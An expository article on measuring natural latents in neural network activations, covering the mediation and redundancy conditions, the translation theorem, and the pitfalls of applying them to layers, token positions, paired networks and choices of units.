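# Measuring natural latents in neural network activations

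## What natural latents are and why people look for them in networks

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between several parts of a system and can be worked out from any one of those parts. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two well-separated pockets of gas in the same container share a temperature, which a thermometer can measure in either pocket. Apart from that temperature, the molecules in one pocket carry next to no information about the molecules in the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that if one statistical model has a variable with these two properties, any other model that makes the same predictions and accounts for the same dependence must also contain that variable.

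A neural network trained on a body of data is also a model of that data, but its internal workings are hard to interpret. For each input, every unit, layer or position in the network computes a number or vector called its activation. If the data have a natural latent, the theorem gives some reason to expect it among the activations, and researchers can use the two properties to test for it without guessing beforehand which concept the network has learned. However, the theorem is about probability distributions, and researchers get only recorded numbers from a network.

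### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The definitions need a little information theory, and one small table can carry all of it. Let X1 and X2 be two variables that each take a value from 1 to 4, with these joint probabilities:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
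| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value of X when the questions are chosen efficiently. X1 has four equally likely values, so H(X1) = 2 bits. Knowing X2 leaves two equally likely values of X1, so the conditional entropy H(X1|X2) is 1 bit. The mutual information I(X1;X2) is H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = 1 bit, which is how much information each variable gives about the other.

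Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one never changes the probabilities of the other. Their mutual information is then zero. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this is true for anyone who already knows the third variable's value.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is zero only when the two are the same. Suppose P is the joint table of X1 and X2, and Q is the table they would have if they were independent with the same row and column totals, which has 1/16 in all sixteen cells. P is twice Q in each of the eight occupied cells, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This equals the mutual information between X1 and X2, because mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and its independent counterpart.

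### Mediation and redundancy

The observables, X1, …, Xn, are the variables whose dependence is to be explained. A latent, Λ, is any further variable defined by its conditional distribution given the observables. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another given the latent:

P[X1, …, Xn | Λ] = P[X1|Λ] · P[X2|Λ] · … · P[Xn|Λ]

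A latent Λ is a mediator if the observables X1, …, Xn are independent given Λ. It satisfies redundancy, and is called a redund, if each observable alone determines Λ, so that there are functions f1, …, fn with Λ = fj(Xj) for every j. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund.

In the table, the natural latent is the label of the block, "upper left" or "lower right". Every row and every column passes through only one occupied block, so either variable alone reveals the label. Within a block, each of the four cells has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, so X1 doesn't help in guessing X2. The label has 1 bit of entropy, the same amount of information that X1 and X2 share. Other candidates can fail because they contain too much or too little information. X1 itself is a mediator, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known, but it is not a redund, because X2 alone leaves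 1 bit of uncertainty about it. A constant is trivially a redund, but it is not a mediator, because it explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2.

For an exact natural latent, redundancy means that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as a deterministic constraint between the observables. One exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. In a table of the joint distribution of X1 and X2, redundancy requires occupied cells in the same row or column to have the same label. If the occupied cells form two blocks with different labels, putting even a one-in-a-million probability into one of the empty cells joins the blocks, so every cell must take the same label and the exact natural latent is lost. Real measurements nearly always give every cell some probability, so only approximate natural latents are of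 interest in practice.

For the approximate case each condition gets an error, ε, in bits. The error of mediation is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of observables and latent and the version that factors as mediation demands:

D( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X1|Λ] · … · P[Xn|Λ] ) ≤ ε

With two observables this is just I(X1;X2|Λ), the information that they still share once the latent is known. The error of redundancy is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after a look at one observable:

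H(Λ|Xj) ≤ ε for every j

Suppose, in the table, that 1 per cent of the probability moves out of the two blocks and spreads evenly over the eight empty cells, and let Λ be the block that X1 belongs to. X1 still fixes Λ, and mediation still holds exactly. X2 now points to the wrong block one time in a hundred, and H(Λ|X2) comes to about 0.08 bits. The block label is then a natural latent to within 0.08 bits, out of the single bit that it contains. (Looser versions of redundancy exist, in which the latent may carry noise of its own, or in which its recovery takes all the observables but one.)

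The gas has the same structure on a much larger scale. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed molecular states of two chunks of a gas at equilibrium, each small compared to the container but holding very many molecules. Each chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the approximate constraint is that the two estimates almost always agree. If you wrote out the table of joint probabilities and sorted its rows and columns by temperature, nearly all the probability would lie in blocks along the diagonal, with slightly blurred edges.

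*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research programme, gives a physical reason why the states should be independent within a block. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so even a tiny imprecision soon destroys the observer's information about everything except the quantities that the dynamics conserve, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This happens to every observer with any initial uncertainty, even a superintelligence. On this account, temperature is a natural summary because of how gases behave, almost regardless of the observer's makeup.

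Whether a system has a natural latent can depend on how we divide it into parts, and many systems have none over the most obvious parts. For example, rolls of a die with unknown bias are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator. But one roll tells an observer very little about the bias, so it isn't a natural latent over single rolls. If we group a thousand rolls into two sets of five hundred, each set gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent over the two sets.

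### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ is a mediator and a latent Λ′ is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. Anyone who knows the value of Λ can therefore work out the value of Λ′.

The exact case with two observables has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so anything computed from X1 is independent of anything computed from X2. Since Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), Λ′ can be computed from either one. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given that value of Λ, which is possible only if it is constant there. So each value of Λ determines a single value of Λ′. In Wentworth and Lorell's picture of a channel, X1 and X2 both contain Λ′ but can share information only through Λ, so Λ must also contain Λ′.

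When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (mediation error of Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

Wentworth and Lorell work this through for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch's majority result is nearly a redund, because the second batch usually has the same majority. They compute that 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain given the second batch, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. Counting that error for both batches, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority with no error, the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

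The majority result is not a natural latent, since a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time have the same majority but very different flips. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both directions: every mediator determines it, and it determines every redund. It therefore contains the least information a mediator can and the most a redund can. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, exactly or to within the summed errors, and for most purposes count as the same variable.

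### The translation guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make the same testable predictions but have entirely different internal structure, so we can't tell from the predictions whether a concept in one has a counterpart in the other. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, with latents ΛA and ΛB, and ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without having seen his model.

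The answer depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on the distribution of the observables, P[X1, X2], although they may disagree about everything else. It also requires Bob's latent, ΛB, to be a mediator, meaning that it accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. If ΛA is a natural latent, then it is a redund, and mediators determine redunds, so ΛB is guaranteed to determine ΛA.

The converse is what makes the conditions more than a convenient special case. Suppose that Alice's latent is a mediator and that she wants the guarantee to hold whatever latent Bob uses. Bob is free to use X1 itself. It is a perfectly legal choice, since X1 mediates trivially between X1 and X2, and so Alice's latent has to be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent has to be a function of X2 as well. But that is redundancy. Among mediators, then, natural latents are the only ones that are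 certain to translate. (Without the requirement that Alice's latent mediate, a constant would pass, since a constant is a function of anything.)

Both assumptions are stronger than they look when Bob is a neural network. The theorem allows for error in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell state the agreement on the observables as exact, and no trained network matches the distribution of its data exactly. A mediator always exists, because X1 is itself one, but learning that a natural latent is a function of X1 tells us nothing new. The guarantee becomes informative when someone finds a mediator inside the network that is much smaller than the data. Even then, the function can be arbitrarily complicated, so a variable can be present in a set of activations in this sense and still be very hard to extract.

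### From a hypothesis about minds to a measuring device

The interest in networks predates the theorem. In 2021, Wentworth described a project to find out whether different minds learn the same abstractions in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divided the hypothesis into three claims: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of learning systems learn to use roughly the same summaries.

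To test the first two claims, Wentworth proposed detailed simulations of realistic systems, to see whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional and whether a person would recognise it. To test the last, he proposed training networks in simulated environments whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then looking for those abstractions inside the networks. He thought the tools for such tests did not yet exist, and he described the end product as a thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard form.

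The hypothesis matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because people's goals depend on their own concepts. People cared about trees and friends long before they knew about quantum fields. If a network had no counterparts to these concepts, it would be unclear how to specify a goal for it. If the hypothesis is true, the network should contain such counterparts.

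By August 2022 Wentworth had shifted the proposal from environments to trained systems. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes a device, probably a short program, that would take in a trained network, perhaps with its training data or a simulator of its environment, and return a data structure representing the network's natural summaries. Wentworth argued that a measuring device is only as good as the regularity behind it. A thermometer is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will cool when they touch, across an enormous range of objects. The regularity behind the pragmascope would be that networks with different designs, trained on the same data, end up with the same summaries or subsets of them.

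This makes the proposal testable. Two networks with the same summaries should make the same predictions about new data. A network should do well on questions about concepts the device reports and badly on questions about other concepts. People should also be able to recognise the summaries on inspection.

Wentworth left the form of the output open. A commenter on the post argued that the hypothesis guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the network, not that it is in a form anyone can conveniently extract. Wentworth mostly agreed. He thought other parts of the mathematics pointed towards a fairly tidy form, but said it was not yet clear how to match the variables in those arguments to anything in a neural net.

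Natural latents gave the project a sharper criterion, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024) applies to a small case. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob's model is a large neural network with messy internals, trained on the same series until its predictions match hers. An interpretability researcher, who tries to work out what the parts of a network represent, examines its activations, taking X1 as the first hundred numbers and X2 as the next hundred. If a set of activation vectors mediates between X1 and X2, those vectors must encode the die's bias, possibly along with other information. If the activations along certain directions can be estimated precisely from either X1 or X2 alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in those activations, though they might capture only part of the bias, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.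 Activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias, up to relabelling and a bounded error.

Much interpretability research reduces a network to a simpler circuit that computes the same thing, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes as the conceptually easier task. The harder and more valuable task is to match something inside the network with something outside it that a person also has in mind. A test of mediation and redundancy would provide statistical grounds for such a match, so a researcher wouldn't need to look at examples and judge that a direction "seems to be about" the bias.

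The theorem does not predict that networks will contain natural latents in any accessible form. Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (November 2025) separates guarantees of translation, which natural latents provide, from claims about the structure of the environment and about which internal representations training tends to produce. Wentworth and Lorell do give informal reasons to expect convergence. A system with limited internal bandwidth that must predict one observable from another benefits from keeping the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with the loss of some inputs benefits from tracking what is redundant. These arguments are plausible but are not proofs, and only measurements on networks could show how far they hold.

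Wentworth now sees more work ahead than he did in 2022, when he estimated that the core theory was 80 per cent complete and saw the measuring device as the next milestone. *The Plan*, from the end of 2025, describes natural latents as an early step. According to it, they reveal a good deal about what information has to pass between parts of a system but much less about how anything represents that information, and how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment is still a wide-open question.

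Applying the test to a network raises a more immediate problem. The theorems assume a known joint distribution over a given list of variables, X1, …, Xn, but a network provides only vectors of real numbers for the inputs the experimenter runs. The experimenter has to estimate the distribution from these vectors, which don't indicate where one variable ends and the next begins, or whether the activations should serve as the observables or as the latent.

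## Deciding what counts as an observable and what counts as the latent

There are three ways to apply the definitions to a neural network. Its activations can be the latent, with pieces of the data as the observables. The activations can instead be the observables, with the latent still to be found. Or two networks can play the roles of Alice and Bob, each supplying a latent for the same data. These choices lead to tests with different meanings, and when the activations are the observables, it is easy to set up a test that every network passes, even an untrained one.

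### Where the randomness comes from

An activation computed from the input qualifies as a latent because it has a conditional distribution given the observables. But the distribution of the observables, P[X], must be specified first, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* starts from a known one. Most trained networks have no internal randomness that could supply this distribution. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) defines a deterministic network as one whose output and internal activations are all functions of the input. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats this as the typical case after training. Dropout adds noise during training by switching off randomly chosen units, but engineers normally turn it off afterwards.

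Whoever picks the inputs usually determines the probabilities. If a researcher runs a network on photographs, P[X] describes the photographs, and an error of 0.1 bits depends on both the network and the photographs. A test that uses only photographs of red bicycles can't find a variable for bicycle colour, because colour has no entropy in those photographs.

Generators are the main exception. An image generator starts from random numbers, and a language model usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the probabilities it computes. These models have their own distribution, so a researcher can test their samples instead of real data.

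### Parts of the data as observables, an activation as the latent

The arrangement closest to the theory takes X1 and X2 from the data. For example, X1 and X2 could be the left and right halves of a photograph, and Λ could be an activation the network computes from the whole photograph. Redundancy then means that either half is enough to predict the activation. Mediation means that the two halves are independent among photographs with the same activation.

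Wentworth and Lorell use a picture of a bicycle to illustrate redundancy. If every small patch of the picture shows the bicycle's colour, then the colour is a redund over the patches. It is unlikely to be a mediator, though, because the patches also share the lighting, the camera angle and the style of the frame. Many individual activations in an image network are probably also redunds but not mediators.

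An activation that meets only one condition is still worth finding, because the theorem that mediators determine redunds requires only one condition of each variable. An activation that meets both contains just what the two halves have in common. A positive result is therefore a finding about the photographs, and all it shows about the network is that the network has a variable for what they share.

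For this reason the choice of data matters as much as the choice of activation. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth says he works on image generators rather than language models because he is interested in physical things, and he thinks patterns in pixels are much easier to connect to the physical world than patterns in text. It is unclear, for example, what a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" implies about people and dogs. Some commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an image is a messy projection of a scene from one angle, while text corresponds much more directly to the concepts people use. The definitions don't favour either kind of data, since two passages of text can serve as observables. But a natural latent over them is primarily a fact about text, and drawing a conclusion about dogs from it requires a further inference.

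### Generators that satisfy mediation by design

If the observables are parts of a generator's output, the generator's design may settle mediation in advance. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns an image into a short vector, and a decoder network, which turns such vectors back into images. In a common design, the decoder uses the vector z to compute a separate probability distribution for each pixel, then draws the pixels independently. The joint distribution of pixels and vector is therefore

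P[X1, …, Xn, z] = P[z] · P[X1|z] · … · P[Xn|z]

This is the mediation condition with z as the latent. The error is zero before training and stays zero whatever the decoder learns, whether the observables are single pixels or patches. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell only had to compute the redundancy error in their coin example, where the flips are independent given the bias.

Redundancy is then the only condition left to test for z, and the full vector will usually fail it. The vector has to record details that appear in only one patch, such as a hat in the top corner, and the other patches may contain no information about the hat. But z is a mediator, so it determines every redund over the patches, and a researcher can look for a function of z that each patch reveals.

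The design guarantees mediation only for the full vector z. If a researcher keeps one coordinate and drops the rest, the patches may still depend on one another through the dropped coordinates, so the researcher has to test whether the kept coordinate mediates.

The guarantee also covers only images sampled from the generator. For real images, a lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's paper bounds the error. If a distribution Q satisfies a factorisation exactly, and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the same factorisation with an error of at most ε. Let P be the joint distribution of real images and the vectors that the encoder assigns to them, and let Q be the joint distribution of images and vectors under the generator. The mediation error on real images is then at most D(P‖Q).

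The usual training loss of a variational autoencoder, averaged over the data, equals D(P‖Q) plus the entropy of the data, which training can't change. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the upper bound on the mediation error. The bound may still be high, because it includes every mismatch between the generator and the images, even those unrelated to dependence between patches.

Some generators compute the image from a random vector without any further randomness. The vector is then trivially a mediator, because once it is known, each patch has only one possible value, and constants are independent of each other. If a generator instead samples its pixels one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, a vector that it starts from is not guaranteed to be a mediator.

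### Activations as observables

A researcher can also look for natural latents among the activations. The inputs still provide the randomness, but the observables are now the vectors that the network computes from them, and the latent can be any further variable. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth briefly suggests that natural latents might be relevant if we view the network as a low-level system in its own right, much as a physicist views a gas. He adds that this does not answer the main question of how a network represents its environment. A positive result would show that two places in the network contain the same information and share no other information.

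Layers are the obvious places to compare, but they make the test worthless. Let A be the vector of activations in one layer and B the vector in a later layer. Without internal noise, and with no other input entering between the two, B = g(A) for some function g. Now take B itself as the latent:

- Redundancy holds exactly. B determines B, and A determines B through g, so H(B|B) and H(B|A) are both zero.
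- Mediation holds exactly. Once B is known, A can't add any information about it, so I(A;B|B) is zero.

B is therefore an exact natural latent between A and B. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so every other natural latent between these layers is a relabelling of B.

This derivation uses only the definitions and works for any g, so a network with random weights would get a perfect score. Suppose A takes the values 1 to 4 equally often. If the weights make B record whether A is above 2, the natural latent is "high or low". If different weights make B record whether A is odd, the natural latent is "odd or even". Both latents are exact and contain 1 bit.

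A little noise between the layers doesn't remove the problem. B still mediates and determines itself, so its only error as a latent is H(B|A), which is small whenever A nearly determines B.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found a similar problem with an older method, the information bottleneck, which looks for a variable T that contains as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. When Y is a function of X, a copy of Y is optimal however the researcher weighs these two aims. An optimal T with less information can report Y with some fixed probability and a constant the rest of the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues concluded that a variable can be optimal in this sense without being an interesting summary of the data. They also showed that these trivial solutions stay close to optimal when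 Y is only nearly a function of X. The natural latent conditions rule out the partial copies, because X and Y remain dependent when T reports the constant, but they don't rule out the full copy.

Let X be a network's input, Y the label it chooses, and H a hidden layer between them. If every path from input to output goes through H, then X can affect Y only through H, and H is an exact mediator. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the same is true of any set of units that separates the input from the output, even one spread over several layers. If a connection skips H, as in networks that add earlier activations to later ones, some of the dependence between X and Y may bypass H.

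Unlike the copy of the later layer, H usually fails redundancy, because the input determines it but the label rarely does. A choice among ten labels contains at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while H may be different for every image. H would pass only if it contained no information beyond what the label shows. So a hidden layer is nearly always a mediator but rarely a natural latent, and it mediates because of the network's wiring, not because of anything the network has learned.

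An informative test needs two observables, neither of which is a function of the other. Separate image patches meet this requirement, and so can separate blocks of units within a layer. The clearest case is a pair of blocks that each receive input from a different patch, as happens in the early layers of many image networks. Let B1 depend only on the left patch and B2 only on the right patch, and suppose that Λ is a natural latent over the patches. Λ must also mediate between the blocks, because the patches are independent given Λ and each block is a function of one patch. But Λ is redundant over the blocks only if each block keeps enough information to recover it. The error H(Λ|B1) therefore measures how much information about Λ the first block lacks, which depends on the network's weights.

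Blocks are harder to interpret when both receive the whole image. The network may send the same pixels to both, and a natural latent between them could then reflect this copying rather than any regularity in the images. Researchers also have to decide how large the blocks should be and whether single units would work equally well.

Separate token positions in a language model look like another good option. Most language models process text from left to right, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. An earlier vector therefore can't determine a later one, which also depends on the tokens in between.

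The later vector, however, does determine the earlier one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, both with random initial weights and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any layer of any model they tested. So the last vector determines the whole prompt, and the prompt determines the vectors at all earlier positions. Nikolaou and colleagues do not discuss natural latents, but their result implies that the vector at an earlier position is an exact natural latent between itself and the vector at a later one, so token positions have the same problem as layers.

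In practice the function from the later vector to the earlier one may be very hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts from the language model GPT-2 Small without error, but it uses the vectors at every position. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work. Rounding can also stop the later vector from determining the earlier one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no coinciding vectors in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models when each activation is rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. A test on token positions can therefore be informative if it rounds the vectors, adds noise to them or allows only simple predictors. These limits must be strong enough that the later vector leaves real uncertainty about the earlier one, and a few coinciding vectors among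 many thousands of prompts would not be enough. Large blocks of units that receive the whole input may need the same limits, since each block alone could identify the input.

Any finite set of recordings has a version of this problem. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the label can be a function of the image because no image occurs twice in the training data. Similarly, if 10,000 photographs all have different left halves and different right halves, each half identifies its photograph. The photograph's number in the list is then an exact natural latent over the halves within that sample, with log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. We learn nothing about photographs in general from this. The conditions have to hold for the wider population of images, and the researcher can only estimate its distribution.

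### Two networks as Alice and Bob

With two networks, a researcher can test the theorem's conclusion as well as its conditions. The observables are again parts of the data. An activation in one network is Alice's latent, ΛA, and an activation in the other is Bob's, ΛB. If ΛA is a natural latent and ΛB is a mediator, then ΛB should determine ΛA, so a sufficiently powerful predictor should be able to compute ΛA from ΛB. Success would be direct evidence that a concept carries over between networks.

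The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same observables, which is easy to satisfy because the researcher chooses the division. Its other two assumptions, that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution and that Bob's latent mediates between the observables, are harder to satisfy in trained networks.

Many networks don't have a distribution over the observables. An image classifier assigns probabilities to labels given an image, but not to the images themselves. To compare such models, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take the distribution of inputs from the data and assume that both models share it. If the observables are two halves of an image, two classifiers therefore agree on the distribution of the halves by assumption. A reply in the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's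 paper confirms that mediation requires the observables to be independent given the latent only under each agent's own model. A classifier has no model of how the halves of an image go together, so the researcher has to check for independence in the data instead, which changes what mediation means.

Language models do assign probabilities to whole texts, and they disagree. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the KL divergence between many pairs of models on 10,000 texts:

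| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Same design and size, different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs from all types | 2.2 (median) |

For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. Even two models that differ only in their random seed are roughly 97 bits apart on a text of average length (972 bytes), or about 0.1 bits per byte. The natural latents in the examples above have errors of a fraction of a bit.

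Two networks may agree more closely on some kinds of text than on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures agreement separately for each context, as the expected KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities. A researcher could use this measure to find passages where two networks nearly agree.

Near agreement is not always enough, however. According to another reply in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, apparently by one of the two, the theorems are not always robust when agreement on the observables is only approximate. (A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, is robust.)

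Even if the KL divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's, D(PA‖PB), is small, Bob's latent can leave a lot of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose that they agree about ordinary images, but Bob also gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to images of pure noise, which Alice rules out. Each half of a noise image consists of 10,000 random black or white pixels. D(PA‖PB) is then only 0.0014 bits. Bob's latent can have the value "noise" for all of these images, since their halves are independent. Alice's latent is a function of the left half, and because she never expects noise, that function can give a different value for every noise pattern. When noise does appear, Bob's latent then leaves 10,000 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which is 10 bits when averaged over Bob's distribution.

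Nielsen and colleagues found a similar gap between exact and approximate agreement for a different kind of correspondence. They studied models that compute a vector for the input and a vector for each possible output, and base the output's probability on the product of the two. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole available space, then each model's input vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues also proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their vectors are far from linear transformations of each other. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, some classifiers with similarly good performance had quite different internal vectors. These results are consistent with the natural latent theorem, which guarantees that some function exists but not that it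 is linear. They suggest that a researcher who looks only for linear translations between networks could miss a nonlinear correspondence.

The remaining assumption is that Bob's latent mediates between the observables. When the observables are image patches, there is no general reason to expect a classifier's hidden layer to do this. A network that only has to name the main object can discard information about the lighting and background, which the patches still share. Single units and single directions are even less likely to mediate, because they contain less information.

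A language model can meet the requirement too easily. Let X1 be the first half of a text, X2 the second half, and ΛB the vector at the last position of X1. ΛB determines X1, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, so it mediates for the same trivial reason that X1 does. ΛB also determines any other network's vector for X1, because that vector is a function of X1. The two networks therefore pass the test even if both have random weights. Apart from such technical problems, the author replying in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper thinks that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is probably deeply confused about both language and abstraction.

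Two generators that draw pixels independently given a latent vector z come closer to what the theorem assumes. Each defines a distribution over images, and its full vector z is a mediator under that distribution. If both fit the same photographs well, they also approximately agree on the observables. The theorem then makes the testable prediction that any property of the first generator's vector that can be recovered from either half of an image alone should also be computable from the second generator's vector. The weak point is that the generators agree only approximately, so a researcher would need to check that rare images, on which the two differ, don't account for most of the error.

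## Choosing the units: neurons, directions, layers or blocks

After settling the roles, a researcher must decide what counts as one variable. A layer of 2,048 units could supply 2,048 observables or two blocks of 1,024, and a latent could be a single unit, a direction (a weighted sum of units) or a whole layer. Relabelling a latent invertibly doesn't change whether it satisfies the conditions, so the conditions don't determine its form. But the result can depend heavily on how the researcher divides the activations into observables.

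### Why the conditions cannot pick out a direction

Let g be an invertible map, so that Λ and g(Λ) determine each other. For a latent with discrete values, neither error changes:

I(X1;X2|g(Λ)) = I(X1;X2|Λ) and H(g(Λ)|Xj) = H(Λ|Xj)

Suppose both halves of every photograph in a collection show a bicycle's colour, a, and the lighting, b, and have nothing else in common. The bicycle is red (a = 1) or blue (a = −1), the light is bright (b = 1) or dim (b = −1), and the four combinations are equally likely. The pair (a, b) is then an exact natural latent over the two halves, with 2 bits of entropy.

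Suppose one network has two units with activations a and b, and another has two units with activations u = a + b and v = b − a, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. Since u and v determine a and b, the pair of activations is an exact natural latent in both networks. Neither of the conditions for a natural latent favours one pair of axes over the other.

Testing single directions doesn't help. Colour alone is a redund, but it isn't a mediator, because the halves still share 1 bit of information once colour is known. The direction 2a + b has a different value for each of the four combinations (3, 1, −1 and −3), so it passes both conditions exactly, although few people would call it a concept. A nonlinear relabelling, the pair (a, m) with m = a·b, also passes both conditions because it contains the same 2 bits as colour and lighting. Here m is 1 for a red bicycle in bright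 light or a blue one in dim light, and −1 otherwise.

This is why natural latents reveal so little about how a system represents information, a limit Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan*. He lists the question of which representations are natural among the next problems to solve. As a partial remedy, he describes looking for components of a latent that are natural over different parts of the system. For example, a patch of wall behind the bicycle might share the bicycle's lighting but not its colour, so lighting alone would be the natural latent between them. This separates lighting from colour as information, but lighting could still have its own unit, as in the first network, or be spread over two, as in the second.

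### Why the division into observables matters

Relabelling an observable is also harmless, so the units within one block can be rotated freely, but mixing units from different observables can change which latents are natural. Suppose that two units both have activation c, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With the units as observables, c is an exact natural latent with 1 bit. Now take the sum and the difference of the two activations as the observables. The sum is 2c and the difference is always zero. The layer still contains the same information, but the two observables share none of it, so the only natural latent is a constant.

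Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables that are separated in space or time, although their proofs don't require this. Two pockets of gas are separate regardless of how a physicist chooses to divide the system, but the units of a layer have no comparable distance between them, so the researcher needs another reason for dividing the layer into particular observables.

### What speaks for and against each unit

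*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), compares candidate units for the related task of tracing how parts of a language model transmit an input's effect to the output. They call these parts mediators in the causal sense, which does not require anything to be independent given them. Many of the trade-offs they describe also apply to observables.

**Single neurons** are parts of the network, so a researcher can list them without training anything further. However, Mueller and colleagues note that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A single neuron probably also contains too little information to determine a latent of more than a bit or two.

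The case for treating neurons as the units depends on where they are in the network. Each layer of a typical language model includes a small network, the MLP, which processes one token position at a time. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its hidden units separately, so those units are preferred axes, and rotating them would change the computation. The MLP's output has no preferred axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. Sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the MLP outputs, and about 200 hidden units reproduced the behaviour almost completely. This is a reason to prefer hidden units when explaining a behaviour. It gives less reason to expect redundancy, because if a few hundred units account for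 most of the behaviour, most other units may contain little of the relevant information.

**Principal directions** are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, in order of variance. They can help separate signal from noise. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports that, in models that match images to text, removing certain noise directions did not affect image classification, while removing the same number of random directions usually made it worse. But activations along different principal directions are uncorrelated by construction, like the sum and the difference in the example above. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, their values along these directions are also independent, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. Principal directions are therefore more useful for reducing each block's dimension before a test than as observables.

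**Sparse autoencoder features** come from a second network, which learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number is a feature, which researchers hope will correspond to a single recognisable concept. Arora and colleagues point out that the reconstruction is imperfect, and that training can split one concept over several features or let a specific feature absorb part of a general one. Features are also problematic as observables, because an efficient sparse code is unlikely to record the same thing twice, and any redundancy between features could come from the autoencoder rather than the original network. They make better candidates for the latent, since a researcher can test whether two blocks of the original units each determine a given feature.

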